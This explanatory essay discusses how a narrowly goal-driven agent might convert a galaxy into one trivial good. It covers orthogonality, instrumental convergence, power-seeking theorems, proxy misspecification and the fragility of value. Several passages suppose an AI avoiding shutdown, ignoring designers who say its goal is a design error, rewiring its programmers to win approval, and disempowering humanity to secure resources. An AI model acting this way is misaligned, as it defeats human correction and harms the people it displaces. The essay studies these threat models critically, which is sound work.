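# Satisficing versus maximising in the long-run future, and the risk of a galaxy filled with one trivial good

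## The cheesecake example and what maximising and satisficing mean

In decision theory, a maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own measure. A satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches the threshold it counts as good enough. The difference is often small in everyday choices, but it grows when an agent controls a whole galaxy. Writers on ethics and the long-run future have asked what such an agent would do and how good or bad the result would be. The agent might be an AI system, a government, or a civilisation that has settled on one idea of the good.

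Suppose an agent values only cheesecake and is capable enough to travel between stars, take planets apart and rearrange their atoms. It bears nobody any ill will, but it ranks a world with more cheesecake above a world with less, and it gives no weight to music, friendship, knowledge or the people living on the planets it could use for ingredients. Given enough time and no serious opposition, this agent would turn the galaxy into cheesecake.

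Cheesecake is a deliberately silly placeholder. If the example used knowledge or happiness, much of the discussion would be about whether a galaxy of knowledge is really such a bad outcome. Hardly anyone thinks a galaxy should be filled with cheesecake, so the discussion can focus on an agent with a narrow objective (a goal that counts one or a few features of the world and gives no weight to the rest) and a great deal of matter to use in pursuing it.

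The example also works with other goods. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford University, offered a less silly case in a live interview, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). Some future party looks for the happiest mind there is, finds that it belongs to a mouse discovering a piece of cheese, and wants to run that mind in parallel across entire galaxy clusters. The reasoning is the same as in the cheesecake example, although a happy mouse plausibly has some value and uneaten cheesecake has next to none.

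### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

Cheesecake also appears in a different argument in the AI literature. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for a book published in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) imagines someone who reasons that the size of the cheesecake a person can make depends on intelligence, that a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human one) could therefore make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument includes no reason to think that the superintelligence would want cheesecake. Yudkowsky calls this mistake of inferring an outcome from capability without considering motive the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

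Yudkowsky finds the same gap in serious claims about AI. Some people argue that nobody should build an AI because it could overwhelm humanity, and others that somebody should because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Each argument also needs support for the claim that the AI would choose to do what it could do. He gives the same answer to people who think a powerful AI would inevitably rewrite its own code and throw off any constraint. It might well be able to, but it would not necessarily choose to. Yudkowsky would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

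The galaxy of cheesecake example avoids this fallacy because it assumes the motive as a premise. It describes what would follow if an agent wanted only cheesecake and could get it on a galactic scale, but gives no reason to think such an agent is likely. Anyone who infers from "a cheesecake maximiser would convert the galaxy" that "a superintelligence will convert the galaxy" commits the fallacy. *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, an entry in the old wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and treats it as a mistake even to ask what "an Artificial Intelligence" will want, since possible designs differ too much for any general answer.

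Knowing an agent's motive does allow some prediction. Yudkowsky compares it to a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't foresee the driver's next turn but knows where the car will end up. Similarly, nobody can say how the cheesecake agent would take a star apart, but it would clearly end up making cheesecake.

The philosopher Colin Allen criticised this style of argument in a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter on the same theme. He grants that the chapter's warnings can hardly be faulted as rules of thumb, and compares them to the stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He also complains that the chapter jumps ahead to a time of superhuman AI without any clue about how the world gets there. This complaint applies fully to the galaxy of cheesecake. The scenario does not explain how an agent came to have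 that goal or that power, so it is worthless as a forecast and can only show what the two would imply together.

### Two rules of choice

Some notation makes the rules exact. Write V(o) for the value that an agent puts on an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes option a. The expected value of the option is the average of those values, weighted by probability:

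EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected value, EV(a). *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) gives an example in which an agent wants to solve a problem in as few moves as possible. It can choose a certain solution in 55 moves or a coin flip between 10 moves and 90. The coin flip averages 50 moves, so a maximiser would choose it. Likewise, a cheesecake maximiser that values each planet of cheesecake equally would give up a certain 50 planets for a coin flip between 10 and 100, because the coin flip averages 55.

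*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about agents that have preferences among gambles. The theorem has four conditions, which are roughly that the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences do not run in circles, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. If the agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a function V such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected V. The numbers in V therefore need not measure pleasure or any other substance.

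Gambles also give a meaning to phrases like "twice as good", which otherwise sound made up when applied to whole futures. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organisation Forethought, counts eutopia (a future that achieves most of what was possible) as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

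A satisficer uses a different rule. It has a threshold T, and it accepts option a if

EV(a) ≥ T

The economist Herbert Simon brought the word "satisficing" into the theory of choice in 1956. He was thinking of creatures with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, which look for food until they find enough instead of searching for the best meal. Satisficers in discussions of the far future may not have these limits, and may accept a good enough option even when they could work out the best one.

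For a cheesecake satisficer with a threshold of 40 planets, the certain 50 planets and the coin flip, which averages 55, are both good enough. The rule doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. A plan that converts the whole galaxy is also good enough, because the threshold sets only a minimum.

### Linear and bounded value

Maximising and satisficing are rules for choosing. An agent's rule is separate from how much its V rises as it gets more resources, and much confusion comes from conflating the two.

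With linear value, each unit of resources adds as much as the one before. If r is the number of galaxies that an agent has turned into cheesecake and k is a constant, then

V(r) = k × r

and the billionth galaxy of cheesecake counts for exactly as much as the first. Bounded value has a ceiling M that no amount of resources can exceed. One simple formula among many is

V(r) = M × r / (r + h)

where h is the amount that gets the agent halfway to the ceiling. Let h be one galaxy. Then one galaxy of cheesecake gives the agent half of M, nine give it 90 per cent and 99 give it 99 per cent. If the universe on offer holds vastly more than 99 galaxies, such an aim is resource-satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources can meet it almost fully.

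The two kinds of agent treat gambles differently. Given a choice between one galaxy for certain and a coin flip between three galaxies and none, the linear maximiser takes the coin flip, which yields 1.5 galaxies on average. The bounded maximiser takes the certain galaxy, which is worth 50 per cent of M to it. Three galaxies are worth 75 per cent, so the coin flip is worth only 37.5 per cent. The bounded maximiser is still a maximiser, so it would accept a hundredth galaxy if it could do so without risking or giving up anything, even though the gain is only about a hundredth of one per cent of M.

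Sandberg told Hear This Idea that most people would call a future of 10^100 people astonishing, but would not think it ten times better if the true figure were 10^101. Nor would they mourn if it turned out to be 10^90, although that is ten billion times smaller. This looks like evidence that value is bounded, or at least levels off, but Sandberg cautions that part of the reaction may only show that human minds cannot grasp numbers on that scale. He is more confident that the value of wealth levels off, since one golden pyramid is probably more than enough for anybody. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* says there are interesting arguments for an upper bound on moral value, so the question remains open for ethics. The cheesecake agent's values, however, are whatever the scenario stipulates, and usually they rise linearly with the amount of cheesecake.

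### The orthogonality thesis

The scenario assumes that a mind intelligent enough to dismantle stars could still care only about cheesecake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final ...", so a very intelligent agent would not necessarily reject such a goal as pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that the agent has for its own sake. Besides paperclips, his examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

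Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very dim agent might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to the goal of making cheesecake, because it is simple and intelligence helps an agent achieve it.

Some of the support comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every truth of ethics and still want only cheesecake. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or could be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Even if a fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, he adds, full rationality may take more than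 intelligence in his sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who is wholly indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, and who could be a superb planner even if this indifference makes him irrational.

That answer protects the thesis partly by narrowing the word "intelligence", so a reader who thinks that real intelligence includes judgement about ends may feel that it only shifts the disagreement to what the word means. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) agrees with Bostrom, using "intelligence" for optimising within a given goal and "wisdom" for judging whether the goal merits optimising at all.

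*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls scenarios that depend on it highly unrealistic. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence already includes values. It adds that classical decision theory assumes the separation by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables.

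The point about decision theory is correct. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The formula for expected value doesn't specify what V is, so V can be the amount of cheesecake. A cheesecake maximiser is therefore a consistent idea, though this doesn't prove that anyone could build one.

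The point about evolution seems weaker as an objection to Bostrom, because it concerns how minds have come about so far. He agrees that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but claims that an artificial mind need not. The evolutionary argument may well lower the odds of a cheesecake agent, but Bostrom says his thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what is likely, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Separately, he remarks in passing, without much argument, that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones.

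The cheesecake scenario needs only a modest version of the thesis, that some highly capable agent could have a narrow objective. If the agent is a human civilisation that has voted for the blissful mouse, the scenario doesn't depend on the dispute about artificial minds.

### How much there is to convert

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) says that our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, many or most of them with planets, and that our descendants might someday settle a large part of the accessible universe. They could settle at most the reachable universe, the set of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. Sandberg said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that reaching other galaxy clusters will be impossible in a few hundred billion years. The number of galaxies an agent can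 settle therefore depends on when it leaves and how fast it travels.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, the speed of light and the physics of information limit how much value any decision can create. This physical limit is different from bounded value. An agent with linear value also runs out of galaxies eventually, but it never comes close to being satisfied, and the last galaxy within range matters to it as much as the first. There are engineering limits too. Sandberg points out that enough gold in one place would collapse into a black hole, so its owner would have to spread it out in orbits, and the same is true of cheesecake.

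## How a narrow objective comes to claim every resource

The cheesecake agent always prefers more cheesecake and gives no weight to anything else. Matter has competing uses (a planet made of cheesecake can't also be home to people), and the agent can reach far more matter than it started with. Its values therefore lead it to take the whole galaxy.

Giving its objective a term for what the cheesecake displaces looks like the obvious fix, but it may change nothing.

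### Dividing matter between cheesecake and lives

Suppose an agent has R units of matter, and each unit can either become one unit of cheesecake or support one flourishing life. If c is the number of units that go to cheesecake and f the number that go to lives, then c + f = R. Suppose also that the agent values both:

U = c + 0.5f

Moving a unit of matter from lives to cheesecake loses 0.5 and gains 1. This holds for every unit, so the agent sets f = 0. With 90 units, all cheesecake scores 90, an even split 67.5 and all lives 45. The agent does care about lives, in the sense that it prefers a life to a bare rock, but it leaves no matter for them because every unit is worth more to it as cheesecake. It would still make only cheesecake if the weight on lives rose from 0.5 to 0.99, but at 1.01 it would make only lives.

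Now keep the weights and change the curve:

U = log c + 0.5 log f

A logarithm rises more and more slowly. An extra unit of cheesecake adds about 1/c to the agent's value, and an extra life adds about 0.5/f. At the best split these amounts are equal, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving matter from one good to the other. Setting 1/c = 0.5/f gives f = c/2, so lives get one third of the matter, or 30 units out of 90. A logarithm has no upper limit, so an agent can split its matter between goods even if its value is unbounded. It is enough that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before.

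Combining the two curves gives a more lopsided result. With U = log c + 0.5f, the agent makes cheesecake until an extra unit adds only 0.5 to U, which happens at c = 2, and gives the other 88 units to lives. All the remaining resources go to the linear term, even though it has the smaller weight.

A flatter curve can't help a good that has no term at all. An agent with U = log c still turns every unit into cheesecake, because a tiny gain beats no gain. A very small weight, on the other hand, can matter a lot when R is large. Take

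U = log(1 + c) + w log(1 + f)

with w at one millionth. The agent supports no lives until it has about a million units of matter. Far beyond that point it gives them roughly a millionth of the total, which in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would be about a hundred thousand stars.

### Leaving out part of what people value

The allocation problem matters for AI design when a person values several things and the machine's objective includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare this to King Midas, who wished for gold without considering food. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot's objective is a proxy that counts only some of these attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

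Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The loss depends on the person's true values. Suppose the robot's proxy is c alone. If the person's true values are c + 0.5f, the robot supports no lives, which is the outcome the person prefers most. If they are c + 2f, the robot achieves a value of R when 2R was possible. If they are log c + 0.5 log f, the robot pushes f towards zero and the person's utility falls without limit.

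The second theorem gives exact conditions for the disastrous case, in which the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level u, whatever optimisation method it uses. One condition is that, for any u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough for this to happen before it reaches its floor.

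Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it uses. With some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The linear allocation example doesn't meet this requirement, because its sensitivities stay at 1 and 0.5. An incomplete objective can therefore do the most harm to people with varied values and diminishing returns, which presumably means most people.

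"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that ranks posts. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement, and can push the other two scores down to zero, ends with about 7.1 on each of the two it counts, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, overall utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

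The theorem assumes that the robot optimises one fixed proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person who keeps revising the proxy can get steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. An agent that is already converting star systems may well fail to meet the last two conditions.

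An objective can also go wrong by counting something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent must then wait about 50 steps before it can try again, so pursuing the goal earns roughly 2 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step for being in the intermediate state, the agent earns more by staying there for ever. Something useful only as a means, such as money, could in this way become the trivial good that fills the galaxy.

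### Why many goals call for more resources

So far R has been fixed, but an agent that can travel between stars can increase it. The usual explanation for why it would do so is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, guard against harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

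Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because filling out a tax return serves many people's goals but nobody has a drive to do it. He argues that certain things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

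His argument that agents would seek resources depends on how little expansion would require. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and a civilisation needs to build only one successful self-replicating probe to begin settling a large part of the universe. Expansion might therefore be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about its home planet, because it could use distant matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan how to use it. An agent that discounts the future might also expand. It puts a low present value on a galaxy that it will reach in a hundred million years, but it discounts the resources needed to launch that late probe by the same factor.

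Bostrom also names exceptions. If space travel takes too many resources, an agent may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and an agent that starts late may find every galaxy taken. Rivals of similar power also complicate the reasoning, and he says nobody fully understands how.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chance that a goal is realised, which fits a goal that an agent either achieves or misses. The cheesecake agent's goal comes in amounts, so expected value is the more natural measure, and it makes expansion easy to justify. If sending a probe means giving up one planet of cheesecake for a one-in-a-million chance of securing a hundred billion planets, the average return is a hundred thousand planets.

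This calculation does not depend on a general thesis about intelligent agents. That thesis concerns how many other goals would lead an agent to act the same way.

### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied that question formally in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time.

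They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the weight on later reward, V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), which here means the reward at s and not an amount of matter, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of the single reward available there. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

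The main theorem concerns where agents end up if they care only about long-run average reward. In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path to three. If any reward function that gives the four states different rewards has those rewards shuffled among them in every possible way, the highest one lands on the left in a quarter of the shuffles and on the right in three quarters, so going right is optimal three times as often. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the first is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the second.

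Shutdown is a single state that an agent can't leave, so most reward functions, counted this way, make avoiding it optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, optimal policies tend to avoid the ghosts, even though most of the reward functions counted are nothing like the game's usual score.

"Most" here counts every shuffle of a reward function as equally likely, but designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems in complicated settings are rarely optimal. Most importantly, the theorem defines power as having options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they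 say they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that the result isn't true by definition. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because gaining power can be a detour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds at least an element of truth in the wider idea, but concludes that it may have little predictive use because there isn't always a way to rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

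### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to hoard resources. Some people reply that such costs shrink for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

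He then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. Each possible world gets a score, drawn independently of the others and with the same expected value. Given any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. When there are more options or a sequence of choices, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its own desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices.

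Gallow doesn't find a bias towards gathering resources, or even towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe exit or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Roulette opens up more future choices, so randomly chosen desires tend to favour it. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false". Gallow considered goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require that either.

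Gallow's argument depends largely on how the agent's desires are drawn. If each world's score is drawn independently, a world with a billion cheesecakes and a world with a billion and one get unrelated scores. Hardly any desire drawn this way is a desire for more of anything, so it isn't surprising that agents with such desires show no general tendency to seek matter. A cheesecake maximiser, however, scores a world higher the more cheesecakes it contains. Gallow's argument therefore seriously weakens the claim that a superintelligence as such would seek resources, but not the claim that a cheesecake maximiser would. The goals that people give to machines plausibly fall somewhere in between, since many of them are quantities, such as profit or watch time, of which more counts as better.

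### The price of leaving people alone

An agent might want more power without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad wants money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor and may give at least modest weight to people elsewhere.

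Showing that AI systems will have imperfect values isn't enough to establish the stronger thesis. Thorstad notes that an AI that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would have imperfect values. Misalignment might be enough if it takes the form he calls rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

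Linear value makes swamping easy under some conditions. Suppose an agent gives each planet of cheesecake a value of 1 and a free humanity on Earth a fixed value B. Sparing Earth means giving up one planet of cheesecake, so the agent spares it if B is above 1 and turns the rest of the galaxy into cheesecake. This case supports Cappelen and colleagues. But suppose that leaving people free also carries a one per cent risk that they stop the agent from taking a hundred billion planets. The agent's expected loss from leaving them free is then about a billion planets, and it grows with the size of the galaxy. If the agent's value has a ceiling M, the same risk lowers its expected value by at most one per cent of M, however many planets there are.

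So a modest concern for people may protect them from an agent that only has a use for their planet, but may not be enough if the agent also sees them as a threat. This doesn't show that real AI systems would have linear values and so little concern for people, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument that they would.

### Would an intelligent agent find the plan absurd?

Another objection is that an AI intelligent enough to convert a galaxy would notice how stupid the plan is. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, makes this objection to scenarios in which an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip or fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal for a happiness-seeking AI had prompted the smiley-face example, had already complained that it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not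 to tell a smiley face from a human one.

In Loosemore's version, any such machine would know that its concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities may be wrong and that its design may contain mistakes. When its engineers tell it that the dopamine plan comes from a design error, the scenario works only if it replies "I don't care." Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and considers it a contradiction. He expects an intelligent machine to notice the problem and rebuild itself along the lines of a human mind, in which many weak constraints operate together and no single goal statement can control the whole system.

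In a reply that Loosemore quotes and rejects, Yudkowsky says the critics imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that reviews its own code and overrules it when the results look wrong. The AI might know that its designers meant real happiness, but that knowledge would change its behaviour only if its motivation already gave some weight to what they meant. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this reply.

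The reply seems right about the supposed contradiction. An agent can agree that its designers blundered when they wrote its goal and still pursue that goal, because a goal, unlike a belief, can't be false. The errors on Loosemore's list are good reasons for a machine to doubt whether its plan will work, but not to doubt whether it should want the result. An agent that wants cheesecake has even less to correct, because it isn't misreading its goal when it fills a galaxy with cheesecake.

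Loosemore's argument is stronger if the machine's objective refers to what people intend, because "That isn't what we meant" would then be evidence about the machine's own goal. Yudkowsky warns that designers could get this instruction wrong too, since an AI that maximises its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. The answer depends on the design. A rule that forbids acting without approval blocks the rewiring, but a machine scored on approval could raise its score by rewiring them.

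In a more recent variant, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, a plan he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. The prompt also probably did not give the model a sole aim, since training had presumably left it with other dispositions, which the refusal reflects. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because he claimed only that understanding is not sufficient for caring. Still, the exchange makes it look less likely that a cheesecake agent would arise because designers wrote a single crude goal by hand into a machine that otherwise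 understands everything they say.

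## How much value a galaxy of one trivial good would lack

The cheesecake agent would count a galaxy of cheesecake as a success. For everyone else, how bad it is depends on whether cheesecake has any value and whether anyone suffers while the agent makes it.

### Worthless, slightly good, or worse than nothing

If uneaten cheesecake is worthless, a galaxy of it is exactly as good as a galaxy of bare rock, and a billion such galaxies are no better than one. The agent may have killed people to get the ingredients, which is a terrible loss, but the cheesecake itself makes things neither better nor worse.

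If cheesecake is worth even a little, the amount of it matters. Suppose value is linear and a galaxy of cheesecake is worth a millionth as much as a galaxy of flourishing lives. Even one cheesecake galaxy would then be worth about a hundred thousand flourishing star systems, far more than a flourishing Earth in an otherwise lifeless universe. A billion cheesecake galaxies would be worth a thousand flourishing ones. But those billion galaxies could have held flourishing lives instead, so filling them with cheesecake would still lose 99.9999 per cent of the possible value.

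Suffering could easily make such a galaxy worse than a lifeless one. The agent gives no weight to whether minds feel pain, so it might run its bakeries with minds that do. Suppose these lives are as bad, for the resources they use, as flourishing lives are good. If they use a millionth of the galaxy's resources, they cancel the entire value of the cheesecake, and if they use more, the galaxy's total value is negative.

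The claim that enough cheesecake would be better than a flourishing Earth resembles what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. This follows from the total view in population ethics, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The cheesecake claim is easier to reject, because a critic can insist that cheesecake nobody eats is worth nothing. That reply doesn't work for a galaxy cluster of blissful mice, because their lives are presumably good for them.

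A ceiling on value doesn't remove the conclusion either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a bounded version of the total view. It adds up everyone's wellbeing, w₁ to wₙ, and puts the sum through a function f that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Because f always rises, a larger sum still gets a higher V. The bounded version therefore ranks any two outcomes that are certain as the total view does, and differs only in how it ranks gambles. Capping the value of cheesecake alone would work better. If all the cheesecake in the universe could never be worth more than one pleasant afternoon, no number of cheesecake galaxies would outrank Earth.

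### The fragility of value

A galaxy of cheesecake would lack everything people care about, so its low value is unsurprising. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that even a future with nearly everything people care about could be almost worthless. Yudkowsky argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

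Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind with all human values except boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third values real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fills the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

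Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect any superintelligence to get bored because boredom is useful. He argues that exploration is useful only up to a point, and that most possible maximisers would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it forever. He thinks the human desire for steady novelty is a quirk of evolution that other minds have no reason to share.

The essay mostly asserts its conclusion, and Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts. How persuasive the examples are also depends on the reader's values. Someone who thinks only the quality of each experience matters might consider a future of one endlessly repeated experience close to the best possible.

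*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Let U be the correct measure of value, and let W be an irrelevant term between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises U + W loses at most one unit of U compared with an agent that maximises U alone, because W can add at most one unit. If one unit of U is a small loss, the agent produces a good world.

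This limits the fragility claim, but only for small, bounded additions. If W is instead the number of cheesecakes, it has no such ceiling, and maximising it can use up all the matter. Omissions are also more dangerous than additions. One reader of the same post objects that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world. That's true of by-products, but friendship isn't a by-product of making cheesecake, and it requires matter that could be made into cheesecake.

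### Measuring futures by gambles

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, extends the worry to futures that sound excellent. They argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value humanity could reach. They define a "fraction of possible value" by extending the comparison between futures and gambles.

They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, so it isn't the best future imaginable. The value v(F) of any other future F is the probability p at which these two prospects are equally good:

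- F for certain
- the best feasible future with probability p, and extinction otherwise

A future F is "mostly great" if its value v(F) is above 0.5, and a eutopia if it is above 0.9. If filling the reachable universe with cheesecake has a value of one millionth, then getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, which few people would find surprising.

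The definition gives a much stranger answer for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in and around a restored Earth. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they bargain instead of fighting, and animals hardly suffer. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, asks whether a guarantee of this future would be better than a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The summary says its authors' intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but argues that those intuitions are mistaken.

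On a linear view, preferring common-sense utopia to the cheesecake universe is a serious mistake. The reachable universe has roughly 10^22 star systems, and common-sense utopia occupies one of them, so its value is about 10^-22. The cheesecake universe has a value of 10^-6, which is 10^16 times greater. A reader who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that value is linear, or to hold that cheesecake has no value.

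### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can ruin a future because the value of the future is something like a product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Each factor x measures how well the future does in one respect, such as happiness, freedom or diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying five factors of 0.8 gives about 0.33, so a future that does well in all five respects achieves only a third of the possible value. One very low score reduces the value far more. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

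They then score five factors at random, with every score from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures in this model have a value of at least 0.24, half that of the 99.9th percentile.

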